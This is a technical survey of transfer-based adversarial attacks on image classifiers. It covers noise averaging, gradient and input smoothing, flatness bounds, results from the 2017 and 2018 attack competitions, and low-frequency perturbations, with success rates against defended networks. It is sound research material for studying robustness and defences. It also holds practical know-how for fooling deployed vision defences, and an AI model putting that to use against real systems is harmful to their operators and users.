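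Two measurements support this. The first used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and two pairs of networks, one similar in design (VGG-13 and VGG-16) and one different (DenseNet-121 and VGG-13). With sigma at 15, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's ordinary gradient rose steadily as the number of noisy copies increased.

The other measurement split ResNet-34's gradient for one photograph into the averaged direction and the remainder perpendicular to it. A small step in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small step in the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the remainder did not change its prediction. This illustrates how part of the gradient can affect only the surrogate, though the result comes from a single image.

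### What the variance-reduced attack achieved

The table compares untargeted iterative attacks with and without noise averaging, which uses 20 noisy copies per step and a sigma of 15. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Data and budget | Surrogate | Target | Plain iterative | With noise averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | ResNet-20 | DenseNet | 85.9% | 97.6% |
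| CIFAR-10, 10 | DenseNet | ResNet-20 | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | LeNet | ResNet-20 | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| ImageNet, 15 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet, 15 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 42.9% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet, 15 | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | 27.6% | 60.7% |
| ImageNet, 15 | VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Averaging also helped one-step attacks on CIFAR-10. With 100 copies, the success rate from ResNet-20 to DenseNet rose from 71.6% to 90.0%.

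On ImageNet, both attacks computed 100 gradients per image. The plain attack took 100 small steps, while the noise-averaging attack took five steps with 20 noisy copies each. The larger number of steps apparently did not handicap the plain attack, although extra steps can reduce transfer. In a separate experiment with the same budget, a plain attack from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images with five steps and 62.2% with 100. Noise averaging raised the rate to 82.2%, so the gain comes from where the attacker takes the gradients rather than how many it takes.

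Noise averaging combines well with momentum. For attacks transferred from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, the success rate was 65.6% with momentum alone, 73.1% with noise averaging alone and 86.5% with both. Noise averaging also helped targeted attacks, which rarely transfer. In one test, the attacker used ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates with a budget of 20, and an attack succeeded if the chosen label was among VGG-16's top five predictions. Noise averaging raised the success rate from 8.1% to 29.7%.

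Averaging LeNet's gradient hardly changed transfer in either the one-step or the iterative attack. LeNet classifies only 76.9% of test images correctly, compared with 92.4% for ResNet-20. Averaging probably didn't help because LeNet's boundaries between classes differ from those of the better models on a large scale as well as a small one, leaving no shared trend to uncover.

In these tests, averaging over more noisy copies always helped, but increasing the noise helped only up to a point. For one-step attacks, the best sigma was about 15 with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and about 20 with DenseNet-161. Too little noise leaves small fluctuations in the loss, while too much averages over images so different from the original that the result no longer describes the loss near it.

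### How fast the averaged gradient can change

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Ultimate Combo* that averaging over noise limits how fast the gradient changes from one image to the next. They assume that the surrogate's loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most some constant $B$ per unit of distance between images. The gradient of such a loss never exceeds $B$ in length, but it may still jump abruptly.

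Write $G_\sigma(x)=\nabla J_\sigma(x)$ for the exact averaged gradient. Its rate of change follows from differentiating the Gaussian density instead of the network:

$$\nabla G_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla J(x+\xi)\,\xi^\top\big].$$

The gradient inside the average is at most $B$ long, and the noise along any one direction has an average absolute size of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Multiplying these gives

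$$\|G_\sigma(x)-G_\sigma(x')\|\le \frac{B}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\|x-x'\|.$$

Doubling $\sigma$ therefore halves the maximum rate at which the gradient can change. The published theorem has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator, but the last integral in its proof gives $\sigma$. More noise makes the gradient steadier in either case.

The theorem applies to the exact average over the noise, but an attacker can only average $m$ samples, and the random error of that estimate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The theorem also doesn't involve a target model. A larger sigma always improves the bound, even past the point where transfer begins to fall, so the bound cannot be used to choose the best sigma.

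Yun and colleagues tested the link between smoothness and transfer by measuring the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps on Inception-v3. Attacks with steadier gradients tended to transfer better. Gaussian noise produced the steadiest gradients, but it transferred slightly worse than a mixture of other image transformations, even though it used 165 copies per step and the mixture used only 30. They concluded that something besides smoothness probably affects transfer.

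### Adding up signs, and noise of a different shape

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples*, changed the way the attacker combines the noisy copies. Their attack takes the sign of each gradient before adding:

$$g_a=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(x_t^{adv}+\xi_i,y)\big).$$

Each copy contributes only the sign of its gradient for each pixel value, so a copy with an unusually large gradient cannot outweigh the rest. The sum of these signs then replaces the gradient in the momentum formula. Huang and colleagues used 30 copies and a sigma of 0.05 on a rescaled pixel range.

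They also combined this attack with gradient smoothing by a 7-by-7 Gaussian kernel, which allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of "Gaussian smoothing". Below, the surrogate is Inception-v3, the budget is 16, and the defended target is an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained with ensemble adversarial training.

| Momentum attack with | Clean Inception-v4 | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
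| No smoothing | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| Gradient smoothing | 47.8% | 12.9% |
| Noise averaging | 80.6% | 26.5% |
| Both | 80.9% | 51.2% |

Adding the spatial filter to noise averaging raised the success rate by only 0.3 points on the clean target but nearly doubled it on the defended target. The small gain on the clean target is consistent with the two operations having the same effect, but the filter evidently also removes something that harms transfer to defended models and that noise averaging leaves behind. Noise averaging requires 30 times as many gradients per step, so the table does not compare the two at equal compute.

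The operations also have opposite effects on the surrogate. Gradient smoothing slightly lowered the success of a one-step attack on Inception-v3, as the first-order mathematics predicts. Aggregating the signs raised the success rate of a one-step attack on the same network from 67.1% to 87.6%. The local gradient is unreliable over a step of 16 levels, and the average over a neighbourhood better predicts where the loss will be high. This result, which doesn't depend on any target model, supports the idea that the loss is jagged.

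Averaging can still weaken longer attacks on the surrogate. When Huang and colleagues used Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, their attack fooled it on only about 95% of images, and a rival attack that used rescaled images did better on clean targets. They suggested that their perturbations underfitted this surrogate and might need more steps.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise between −0.08 and 0.08, and the attack worked equally well. They concluded that the type of noise was "not the key factor". The two kinds had nearly the same spread, since uniform noise on that interval has a standard deviation of 0.046. The result is not surprising, because a network's response to noise depends largely on weighted sums over many thousands of pixel values, and such sums are close to Gaussian for either kind of noise. It implies that the attacker should care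 about the spread of the noise and the number of copies. The Gaussian shape mainly makes the proofs easier. Yun and colleagues, for example, extend their theorem only to noise whose density has no sharp changes, which excludes uniform noise because its density cuts off abruptly.

### Flat regions and bounds on transfer

More recent theory concerns whether the finished adversarial example lies in a flat region, where small further changes to it hardly affect the loss. Researchers hope that the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's. An example on a broad plateau of the surrogate's surface would then still have a high loss on the target, while one on a narrow peak would not.

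Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, turned this into a bound. They treat the surrogates as $K$ random draws from one distribution of models, $P_S$, and the target as a draw from another, $P_T$. The risk $R$ of an example $\hat x$ measures how badly the attack fails on average, so low risk is good for the attacker. With high probability,

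$$R_T(\hat x)\le \hat R_S(\hat x)+\Big[\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(\hat x+e)-\hat R_S(\hat x)\Big]+\frac{1}{c_1}D(P_T\|P_S)+c_2r+\varepsilon_K .$$

The term $\hat R_S$ is the average failure on the surrogates used. The bracketed term is the sharpness, which measures how much worse the attack could become after the most damaging further change of length $\rho$. The term $D$ measures how differently the two groups of models respond to examples that work on the surrogates. The constant $r$ caps the surrogate risk of the examples under consideration, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ must satisfy a condition on the surrogate losses. The term $\varepsilon_K$ accounts for the limited number of surrogates.

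Noise averaging is only loosely related to the bracket. It raises the average loss over random directions, while the bracket depends on the single worst direction, which random noise will almost never hit. Because $\varepsilon_K$ has $K-1$ in its denominator, the bound guarantees nothing with one surrogate, the usual case in these experiments. The attacker also cannot compute $D$, which requires the target. Zheng and colleagues use the formula to guide design and conclude that flatness alone is not enough for high transfer. They class input transformations as attempts to reduce $D$, because the transformations simulate other models.

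Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that attacks can also mistake a poor region for a flat one. They measure zeroth-order flatness as the largest change in the loss within a neighbourhood of radius $\xi$, and first-order flatness as $\xi$ times the largest gradient there. A search based on zeroth-order flatness can settle in a poor region if the radius is too small. One based on first-order flatness can stop on a small level patch surrounded by steep changes, which they call deceptive flatness. Their attack seeks regions flat by both measures.

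With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack fooled Inception-v4 on 95.2% of images. The best earlier attack in the comparison, which penalises large gradients, reached 90.5%, and an attack based on the loss difference reached 80.6%.

It is less clear whether the double measure of flatness caused the improvement. At each of 20 random points around the image, the attack computes gradients at four nearby positions and adds them up. The flatness terms have a weight of only about 0.003 under the published settings, so each step follows almost exactly the sum of the ordinary gradients. When Zhang and colleagues dropped three of the four gradients from the sum but kept the flatness terms, the attack became much weaker. In practice, the attack is therefore largely another way of averaging gradients over a neighbourhood, using points sampled uniformly up to 48 levels away.

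### A bound that includes the target's gradient

The signed-ensemble Gaussian attack (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *SEGA*) targets models that score the quality of a photograph from 0 to 100. It averages each surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of the image, averages the results over several surrogates, and takes one sign step. A mask then removes the perturbation at pixels where it would be easy to see or would barely affect the score.

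Their theorem compares the averaged gradient $\hat g$ with the gradient of the target model $h$. It assumes that the target's gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that every surrogate's score lies within $C$ of the target's score for every image. For an image with $n$ pixel values,

$$\|\hat g(x)-\nabla h(x)\|\le\Big(L\sigma+\frac{C}{\sigma}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|u\|\approx\sqrt n ,$$

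where $u$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first term is the error from averaging over too wide a neighbourhood. The second comes from disagreement between the models, which noise averaging suppresses because a small difference in scores can produce only a small difference in the averaged gradients. The bound is lowest at $\sigma=\sqrt{C/L}$, so an attacker should add more noise when the surrogates are worse imitations of the target and less when the target's own gradient changes quickly.

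In the experiments, the attack also grew stronger and then weaker as sigma increased. A lower correlation between the scores before and after the attack means a stronger attack. Against the model DBCNN, the linear correlation fell from about 0.7 to 0.6 as sigma rose from 5 to 10 levels, then climbed to nearly 0.8 at 25 levels. In a separate comparison, noise averaging alone reduced the rank correlation from 0.836 to 0.670, and using three surrogates instead of one reduced it to 0.786. Combining the two reduced it to 0.571.

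The theorem does not explain why extra surrogates help, since $C$ is set by the worst surrogate, and adding a model can raise $C$ but never lower it. The factor $\sqrt n$ also makes the bound very loose for a full-size image. On a second collection of photographs, Liu and colleagues' attack reduced the rank correlation of the model LinearityIQA only to 0.800, while a plain one-step attack from the most favourable single surrogate reduced it to 0.710. The mask may account for part of that shortfall.

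### Smooth surrogates that disagree with the target

Smoothness is not sufficient for transfer, as two linear models show. Suppose the surrogate's loss is $x_1+x_2$ and the target's is $x_1-x_2$. Both are smooth, and averaging over noise changes neither gradient. An attacker following the surrogate's gradient raises both pixels by $\alpha$, which raises the surrogate's loss by $2\alpha$ and leaves the target's loss unchanged.

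Real networks show the same limit in a milder form. Zhang and colleagues' images fooled Inception-v4 95.2% of the time, but the same images fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 only 56.7% of the time and a defended Inception-ResNet-v2 50.9%. An example's flatness on the surrogate does not depend on the target, so the differences must come from the targets. The success rate of the attack based on loss differences fell further, from 80.6% on Inception-v4 to 8.3% on the defended network.

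Transfer success also depends on which model is the surrogate and which is the target. In the ImageNet tests of the variance-reduced attack, noise averaging raised the success rate of attacks crafted on VGG-13 against DenseNet-121 from 24.1% to 49.2%, still far below the 82.2% in the opposite direction. A jagged loss surface in the surrogate can explain part of such a gap, but most of the gap remained after averaging.

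The overall similarity of the perturbations is also an unreliable measure of agreement. Huang and colleagues compared perturbations from four surrogates and found that aggregating signs made them more alike in iterative attacks, but hardly at all in one-step attacks. Yet with aggregation, one-step attacks crafted on Inception-v3 succeeded against Inception-v4 47.0% of the time, up from 26.7%. Evidently, a perturbation can improve in the few directions that matter to a target while most of its pixels remain specific to the surrogate.

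### What carries over to a spatial blur

With blur, as with noise, an attacker gains by discarding the parts of the gradient that the target does not share, and an intermediate strength of smoothing works best. But a noise sigma of 15 levels doesn't indicate what a blur's sigma in pixels should be, because the two measure different things in different units.

The smoothness theorem does not carry over. Its proof differentiates the density of the noise, and a blur has no noise, only one blurred copy of each image. What input blur does to the curvature of the loss follows from the chain rule. If $H$ is the surrogate's matrix of second derivatives at the blurred image, the attacker's loss $J(Kx,y)$ has the matrix

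$$K^\top H K .$$

A Gaussian blur with a sigma of one pixel keeps 0.7% of the height of one-pixel stripes. Because the blur enters twice, the curvature of the loss along those stripes falls to about 0.005% of its original value. Along a wave with a 32-pixel cycle, about 96% of the curvature remains. Input blur therefore makes the loss almost flat along fine patterns but leaves it about as jagged as before along coarse ones. Noise averaging can smooth the loss along both, because its effect depends on how abruptly the loss varies, not on how fine the pattern is.

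Smoothing the gradient does even less to smooth the loss. If the surrogate's gradient jumps between two steps, the coarse part of the jump still passes through the kernel.

The bound for the signed-ensemble attack also fails for a blur. Two models with nearly equal scores must have similar gradients after noise averaging, but after a blur, a tiny, rapid ripple in one model's response to a coarse pattern can still make the gradients differ greatly. The bound by Zheng and colleagues applies to a blurred attack because it covers any finished example, but a blur makes the loss flat towards fine detail, which does not control the worst direction in the bracket.

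The shape of a blur kernel can still matter, despite the result on uniform noise. A plain average over five pixels has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$ pixels and keeps 20% of the amplitude of one-pixel stripes, while a full Gaussian with the same standard deviation keeps about 0.01%. Differences in shape average out over thousands of noisy pixel values, but not over the few weights in a blur kernel.

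One experiment connects averaging over noise with Gaussian blur. It used the variance-reduced attack to compute adversarial examples on DenseNet-121, then counted how many stopped fooling ResNet-34 after the images were altered further. These examples survived Gaussian blur much better than those from ordinary attacks, even though they had been optimised only against random noise. Averaging may have cancelled fine patterns whose gradients changed from one noisy copy to the next, leaving a coarser perturbation. But the examples also survived rotation, added noise and JPEG compression better, so they may simply have been further past the target model's decision boundary.

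## Results from attack competitions and translation-invariant attacks

Two public contests tested transfer attacks against defences that other teams had written. Google Brain organised the first for the 2017 NIPS conference. The second, the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), had nearly the same rules. Teams could enter an untargeted attack, a targeted attack or a defence. Attackers submitted a finished program and could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer or guess which networks the defenders would use.

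According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers of the 2017 contest ran 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks on 5,000 secret photographs and gave the resulting images to 107 defences. An attack scored a point each time it succeeded on one image against one defence. Sharma and colleagues describe how the limits changed in 2018, and *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes the new scoring of defences.

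| | NIPS 2017 | CAAD 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 4 to 16, set by the organisers | 32 |
| Time limit | 500 seconds per 100 images | 1,000 seconds per 1,000 images |
| Graphics processor | Tesla K80 | Tesla P100 |
| A defence's score | average accuracy over all attacks | share of images classified correctly under every attack |

The contestants who used smoothing applied it to the gradient rather than the image, so their results are only indirect evidence about input blur.

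### The 2017 contest

The momentum attack won the untargeted track using eight surrogates. It succeeded on 78.2% of image-defence pairs, compared with 34.6% for the one-step baseline. The same team won the targeted track with 40.2%, but little of that success came from transfer. The team had seen no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it attacked networks that defenders were likely to use. One obvious choice was the organisers' baseline defence, a public Inception-ResNet-v2 from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which many teams built into their entries.

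A larger perturbation budget helped only a little. Dong and colleagues ran the targeted momentum attack with six surrogates and a budget of 48, three times the contest's maximum. Against networks outside the surrogate set, the attack produced the chosen label on 11 to 18% of images when the network was clean and on at most 0.9% when it was adversarially trained.

In *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, the contestant toshi-k describes an iterative attack that already smoothed the gradient with a spatial filter to encourage transfer. The attack used three surrogates, two of them adversarially trained. toshi-k found that smoothing did not weaken the untargeted version, which came fifth, and set the filter aggressively. In the targeted version, which came ninth, smoothing sometimes made the attack worse, so toshi-k chose its level very carefully. One would expect this in a contest where targeted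 entries scored mainly by fooling their own surrogates, since smoothing improves transfer but somewhat weakens the attack on the surrogate.

toshi-k's attack was also unusually consistent. It still fooled the defence that resisted it best on 33.2% of images, while the winning attack's lowest rate was 13.6%. The second-placed attack did slightly better on this measure, at 34.1%, by averaging gradients over randomly warped images. The scores therefore can't show how much of toshi-k's consistency came from smoothing.

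Yerkebulan Berdibekov's defence, which came fourth, passed each image through a 2-by-2 median filter and then to four adversarially trained networks. In Berdibekov's tests, adversarial examples computed on those networks fooled them on every image without the filter and on 39.4% of images with it. But during the contest, attackers developed smoothed adversarial examples that fooled defences of this kind up to 50 to 60% of the time. This fits the prediction that smoothing works well against a target that filters its input, although Berdibekov's account does not compare the same attack with and without smoothing.

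The other case is the guided denoiser, which won the defence track with an average accuracy of 95.3%. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports that its accuracy was 0.04% in a later test against the five best attacks from 2017, with a budget of 32 and the stricter 2018 scoring. Leaving out two of the attacks raised it to 13.4%. One was toshi-k's, and the other used a trained network that covered images in patterns like jigsaw pieces. The test doesn't separate the effects of these two attacks, and its budget was double the one used to train the denoiser, but it suggests that ordinary attacks had made the defence look stronger than it was.

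### The 2018 targeted winner

Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks in 2018. For the targeted track, they started from the previous year's winning attack and its five surrogates, which were Inception-v3 and four adversarially trained networks. The tighter time limit allowed only ten steps. They added a Gaussian filter on the gradient, random resizing and padding of the input, or both, and measured how often each target model predicted the chosen label. Their paper does not give the filter's size or sigma.

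The table shows their results on 1,000 public development images with a budget of 32. NASNet is a clean classifier designed by automated search. The last two defences were the team's own. One keeps only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, leaving four brightness levels. The other resizes and pads the image at random, drops a tenth of its values and fills the gaps by smoothing.

| Target | Overlap with the surrogates | Momentum | With resizing | With gradient smoothing | With both |
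|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | is a surrogate | 99.7% | 73.5% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 | is a surrogate | 87.4% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 72.7% |
| NASNet | none | 0.12% | 0.86% | 29.6% | 45.9% |
| Guided denoiser | two of its four networks | 0% | 0.05% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Randomised defence | its only network | 0.05% | 17.6% | 45.3% | 58.4% |
| Two-bit defence | four of its five networks | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.15% |
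| Dropout defence | one of its two networks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |

The results on NASNet are the clearest evidence of transfer between models, because it was not among the surrogates and had no defence. Smoothing raised the success rate on NASNet from almost zero to 29.6%, and adding random resizing raised it to 45.9%.

The attacker had the weights of networks used in both the denoiser and the randomised defence, so their high figures don't measure transfer to unseen models alone. The randomised defence randomly resizes and pads the image before passing it to the defended Inception-ResNet-v2. Without smoothing, the attack produced the chosen label for 87.4% of images when that network was used alone, but for only 0.05% when the image was first resized and padded. With smoothing, the rates were 82.4% and 45.3%, so the filter mainly helped the perturbation survive the resizing. The denoiser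 shared two networks with the attacker, which may be why it was easier to fool than the undefended NASNet.

Smoothing also needed fewer steps than random resizing. On the denoiser, smoothing achieved far more in ten steps than the 16.2% that resizing reached in 100. After 1,000 steps, resizing reached 71.5% on NASNet and 68.9% on the denoiser, while the momentum attack on its own stayed below 1% on all three targets. Sharma and colleagues were surprised that smoothing improved transfer so much while weakening the attack on the surrogates so little. They could not explain this and recommended further study.

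The same attack almost never produced the chosen label on the two stricter defences, even though both contained surrogate networks. Those defences also misclassified 10.7% and 22.2% of unaltered photographs, compared with 1.7% for the denoiser. Sharma and colleagues did not repeat the comparison at a budget of 16, so it is unclear from their table whether smoothing would have made the targeted attacks of 2017 succeed.

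Their winning untargeted entry used no smoothing. They took the network behind the jigsaw patterns, which another team had trained for budgets up to 16, and doubled its perturbations. In development tests, this fooled the denoiser on every image, while a momentum attack with eight surrogates and seven steps fooled it on 69.9%. The contest results therefore support smoothing as a way to improve poor targeted transfer under a tight time limit, but not as the best way to make an untargeted attack.

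### Translation-invariant attacks on eight defences

The contest defences soon became standard targets for new attacks. Xie and colleagues combined random resizing with momentum and reached an average success rate of 73.0% against the top 2017 defences and the official baselines, 6.6 points above the winning attack. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* then tested what gradient smoothing adds to such attacks. The experiments used ten-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 1,000 public contest images, and convolved each gradient with a 15-by-15 Gaussian kernel. The paper derives this convolution as an average over shifted images.

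All the surrogates were clean networks, so this is a better test of transfer than one where the attacker has a defended network's weights. The eight targets were three networks with ensemble adversarial training, the top three defences from 2017 and two defences that process the image before classifying it. One of those two applies JPEG compression, and the other uses total variation minimisation, which rebuilds the image with less pixel-to-pixel variation.

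| Target | Momentum, one surrogate | With smoothing | DIM, four surrogates | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended Inception-v3 (3 training models) | 20.5% | 35.8% | 66.0% | 84.8% |
| Defended Inception-v3 (4 training models) | 17.4% | 35.1% | 63.3% | 82.7% |
| Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 | 9.5% | 25.8% | 45.9% | 78.0% |
| Guided denoiser | 6.9% | 25.7% | 57.7% | 82.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 8.7% | 23.9% | 51.7% | 81.4% |
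| JPEG compression | 20.3% | 28.2% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Total variation minimisation | 19.4% | 34.9% | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| Third-placed 2017 defence | 12.9% | 26.7% | 63.7% | 83.1% |

The single surrogate in the table is Inception-v3. Smoothing raised the momentum attack's average success rate from 14% to 30%. It raised the average for DIM, the random-resizing attack, from 62% to 82% with four surrogates. Smoothing can also replace extra surrogates. DIM with smoothing averaged 61% with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the only surrogate, about the same as DIM without smoothing on all four.

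Smoothing gave the smallest gain against JPEG compression in both comparisons. This seems to conflict with the idea that smoothing works by getting past filters, since JPEG compression discards fine detail. However, the attack with four surrogates already fooled this defence on 82.5% of images, so enough of its fine detail evidently survived the compression. A filter in front of the target gives smoothing an advantage only if it removes what the attacker would add without smoothing.

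The eight targets are also not fully independent. The resizing defence uses the defended Inception-ResNet-v2 that appears separately in the table, and according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, the denoiser uses it as one of its four classifiers. Three of the four people who developed the translation-invariant attack had also been on the team that built the denoiser, though they built it before the attack and so could not have designed it to fail. All eight targets date from 2018 or earlier, and later defences may respond differently.

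### Small gains on clean targets

An appendix to the paper repeats the tests on clean targets with a smaller, 7-by-7-pixel kernel. The stated reason is that clean models already rely on similar regions of the image. The results fall into two groups.

| Surrogate and clean target | Momentum | With smoothing | DIM | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | 47.1% | 52.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
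| Inception-v4 to Inception-v3 | 67.1% | 68.6% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-v2-152 to Inception-v4 | 48.1% | 50.9% | 77.8% | 73.9% |
| Inception-v3 to VGG-16 | 50.3% | 63.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Inception-v4 to ResNet-v1-152 | 43.2% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 59.8% |

When the target was one of the four networks that also served as surrogates elsewhere in the study, smoothing added 1 to 5 points to the momentum attack, while its effect on DIM ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3. For the other two targets, VGG-16 and ResNet-v1-152, smoothing added 8 to 15 points with every surrogate and attack.

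The one-dimensional example predicts this pattern if the first group of networks shares more fine detail with the surrogates than VGG-16 and ResNet-v1-152 do. The experiments did not measure that directly, but they do show that two undefended models can differ enough for smoothing to help. The gain on VGG-16 was about as large as the gain on several defended targets.

### Kernel shape, kernel size and the type of budget

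The translation-invariant experiments also compared three 15-by-15 kernels: a Gaussian, a linear kernel whose weights fall in a straight line from the centre, and a uniform kernel that gives every pixel the same weight. With DIM on Inception-v3, the average success rates on the eight defences were 41% with the Gaussian kernel, 40% with the linear kernel, 30% with the uniform kernel and 20% without smoothing. For the one-step attack, the rate was 27% with the linear kernel and 25% with the Gaussian.

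The exact Gaussian shape therefore matters little. The uniform kernel's poor result is harder to interpret, because that kernel also smooths more heavily. Its standard deviation is 4.3 pixels in each direction, compared with 3.2 for the linear kernel and no more than 3.4 for the Gaussian. A narrower uniform kernel might have done better.

The researchers tested Gaussian kernels from 1 by 1, which leaves the gradient unchanged, to 21 by 21, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and five of the defences as targets. Success rose with kernel size at first and levelled off beyond 15 by 15, so they chose that size for the main experiments. Because their formula makes sigma proportional to the kernel's radius, larger kernels also blurred more. Success did not fall clearly even at 21 by 21, so the test did not reach the point at which smoothing becomes too strong. All the targets were defended models,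 so these results don't establish that 15 by 15 suits undefended ones.

The effect of smoothing also depended on the type of budget. In another set of tests, the attacker could change some pixels more than others as long as the root-mean-square change stayed within 10 levels. With four surrogates, smoothing raised the momentum attack's average from 36% to 54%. It raised the one-step attack's average only from 21% to 22%, compared with 21% to 36% under the usual limit on each pixel. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

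### Rewarding smooth perturbations

In 2018, Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, reached a similar result by another route. They left the gradient of the classifier's loss unfiltered and added a term to the attack's objective that favours smooth perturbations:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; J(x+\delta,y)+\lambda\,D(x,x+\delta)+\eta\sum_i\big|(B*\delta)_i\big| .$$

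Here $D$ measures how much the perturbation changes the surrogate's internal responses, and $B$ is a 3-by-3 filter that averages each pixel of the perturbation with its neighbours. The constants $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set the weight of each term.

The last term rewards smooth perturbations, although it is usually called a smoothness penalty. If every pixel moves by 16 levels, the size of the local average is 16 when they all move the same way, 5.3 when they form stripes one pixel wide, and 1.8 when they form a checkerboard. The term therefore pushes each pixel in the direction its neighbourhood is already moving. Zhou and colleagues argued that this helps because the early layers of a network smooth out rapid variation in the input, which weakens fine perturbations.

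They tested the smoothness term separately from the term for internal responses, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and five steps. Compared with the plain iterative attack, adding the smoothness term lowered the accuracy of all four adversarially trained targets. It also strengthened the attack on the clean ResNet-v2, but slightly weakened it on Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and the surrogate itself. The term for internal responses greatly strengthened the attack on clean networks but helped only slightly on adversarially trained ones. With both terms, the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 classified 68.8% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 93.9% under the plain iterative attack and 90.6% under the momentum attack.

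In both Zhou and colleagues' experiments and the translation-invariant ones, smoothing helps most reliably against adversarially trained targets and can slightly hurt transfer between related clean networks. The best filter size differs, however. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged their filter from 3 to 9 pixels across, transfer became slightly worse on every target, whereas the translation-invariant attack kept improving up to about 15 pixels. The translation-invariant filter smooths the gradient, while Zhou and colleagues' filter only measures how smooth the perturbation is, so a size that works well in one attack is a poor guide to the other.

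## Controlled experiments on which frequencies transfer

A low-pass filter limits a perturbation to low frequencies, but it also leaves far fewer components for the attacker to adjust. Either effect could improve transfer, since a perturbation with fewer adjustable components is less able to overfit the surrogate model, whatever its frequency. Sharma and colleagues separated the two effects in their 2019 paper, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, by comparing filters that keep the same number of components at different frequencies.

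### Masks with equal numbers of components

The discrete cosine transform turns each colour channel of a 299-by-299 perturbation into 299 × 299 wave amplitudes. A mask $m$ of zeros and ones removes some of them, and the inverse transform turns the rest back into pixels:

$$F(\delta)=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(m\odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big).$$

The attack is the perturbation smoothing described earlier, with this mask as the filter. Each of the four masks keeps $n^2$ amplitudes:

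- The low mask keeps the $n\times n$ block with the lowest frequencies in both directions.
- The high mask removes a block of low frequencies and keeps the rest. At $n=128$ it keeps waves that are among the 29 highest frequencies in at least one direction.
- The middle mask removes equal numbers of low and high components.
- The random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns of amplitudes. Its results are averages over three draws.

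If a smaller search space were enough to improve transfer, all four masks should help. The table shows how severe the low mask is. Its last column gives the Gaussian that would halve the amplitude of the shortest wave the mask keeps. This comparison is approximate because the mask cuts off frequencies sharply, while a Gaussian reduces them gradually.

| $n$ | Share of components kept | Shortest wave the low mask keeps | Comparable Gaussian sigma |
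|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 73% | 2.3 pixels | 0.4 |
| 128 | 18% | 4.7 pixels | 0.9 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 9.5 pixels | 1.8 |
| 32 | 1.1% | 19 pixels | 3.6 |

Sharma and colleagues ran the momentum attack on the 1,000 public contest images. Untargeted attacks had a budget of 16 and took one or ten steps. Targeted attacks had a budget of 32 and took ten steps.

The six targets were the clean model NASNet, an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training, and four copies of that defended network, each behind the filter from one of the top four defences of 2017. The filters were a trained denoiser; random resizing and padding; a mixture of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations; and a median filter. Because five of the six targets share one classifier, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

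To test transfer, Sharma and colleagues crafted attacks on one of four sets of surrogates: Inception-v3 alone, three clean networks, one adversarially trained Inception-v3, or three adversarially trained networks. None of the sets included a target's classifier. They also attacked the two unfiltered targets directly. In a "grey-box" test, the attacker had access to the defended classifier but not to the filter in front of it.

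### What the low mask improved

The low mask beat the high, middle and random masks in every setting. The other masks shrank the search space by the same amount, so a smaller search space can't explain the benefit.

The low mask also beat an unrestricted attack on some targets but not others. With separate surrogates, it made untargeted attacks much more effective against the defended targets. It also did much better in the grey-box test. The low-frequency attack, even when targeted, succeeded equally often with and without the denoiser that had won the 2017 contest. This fits the earlier argument about targets that filter their input.

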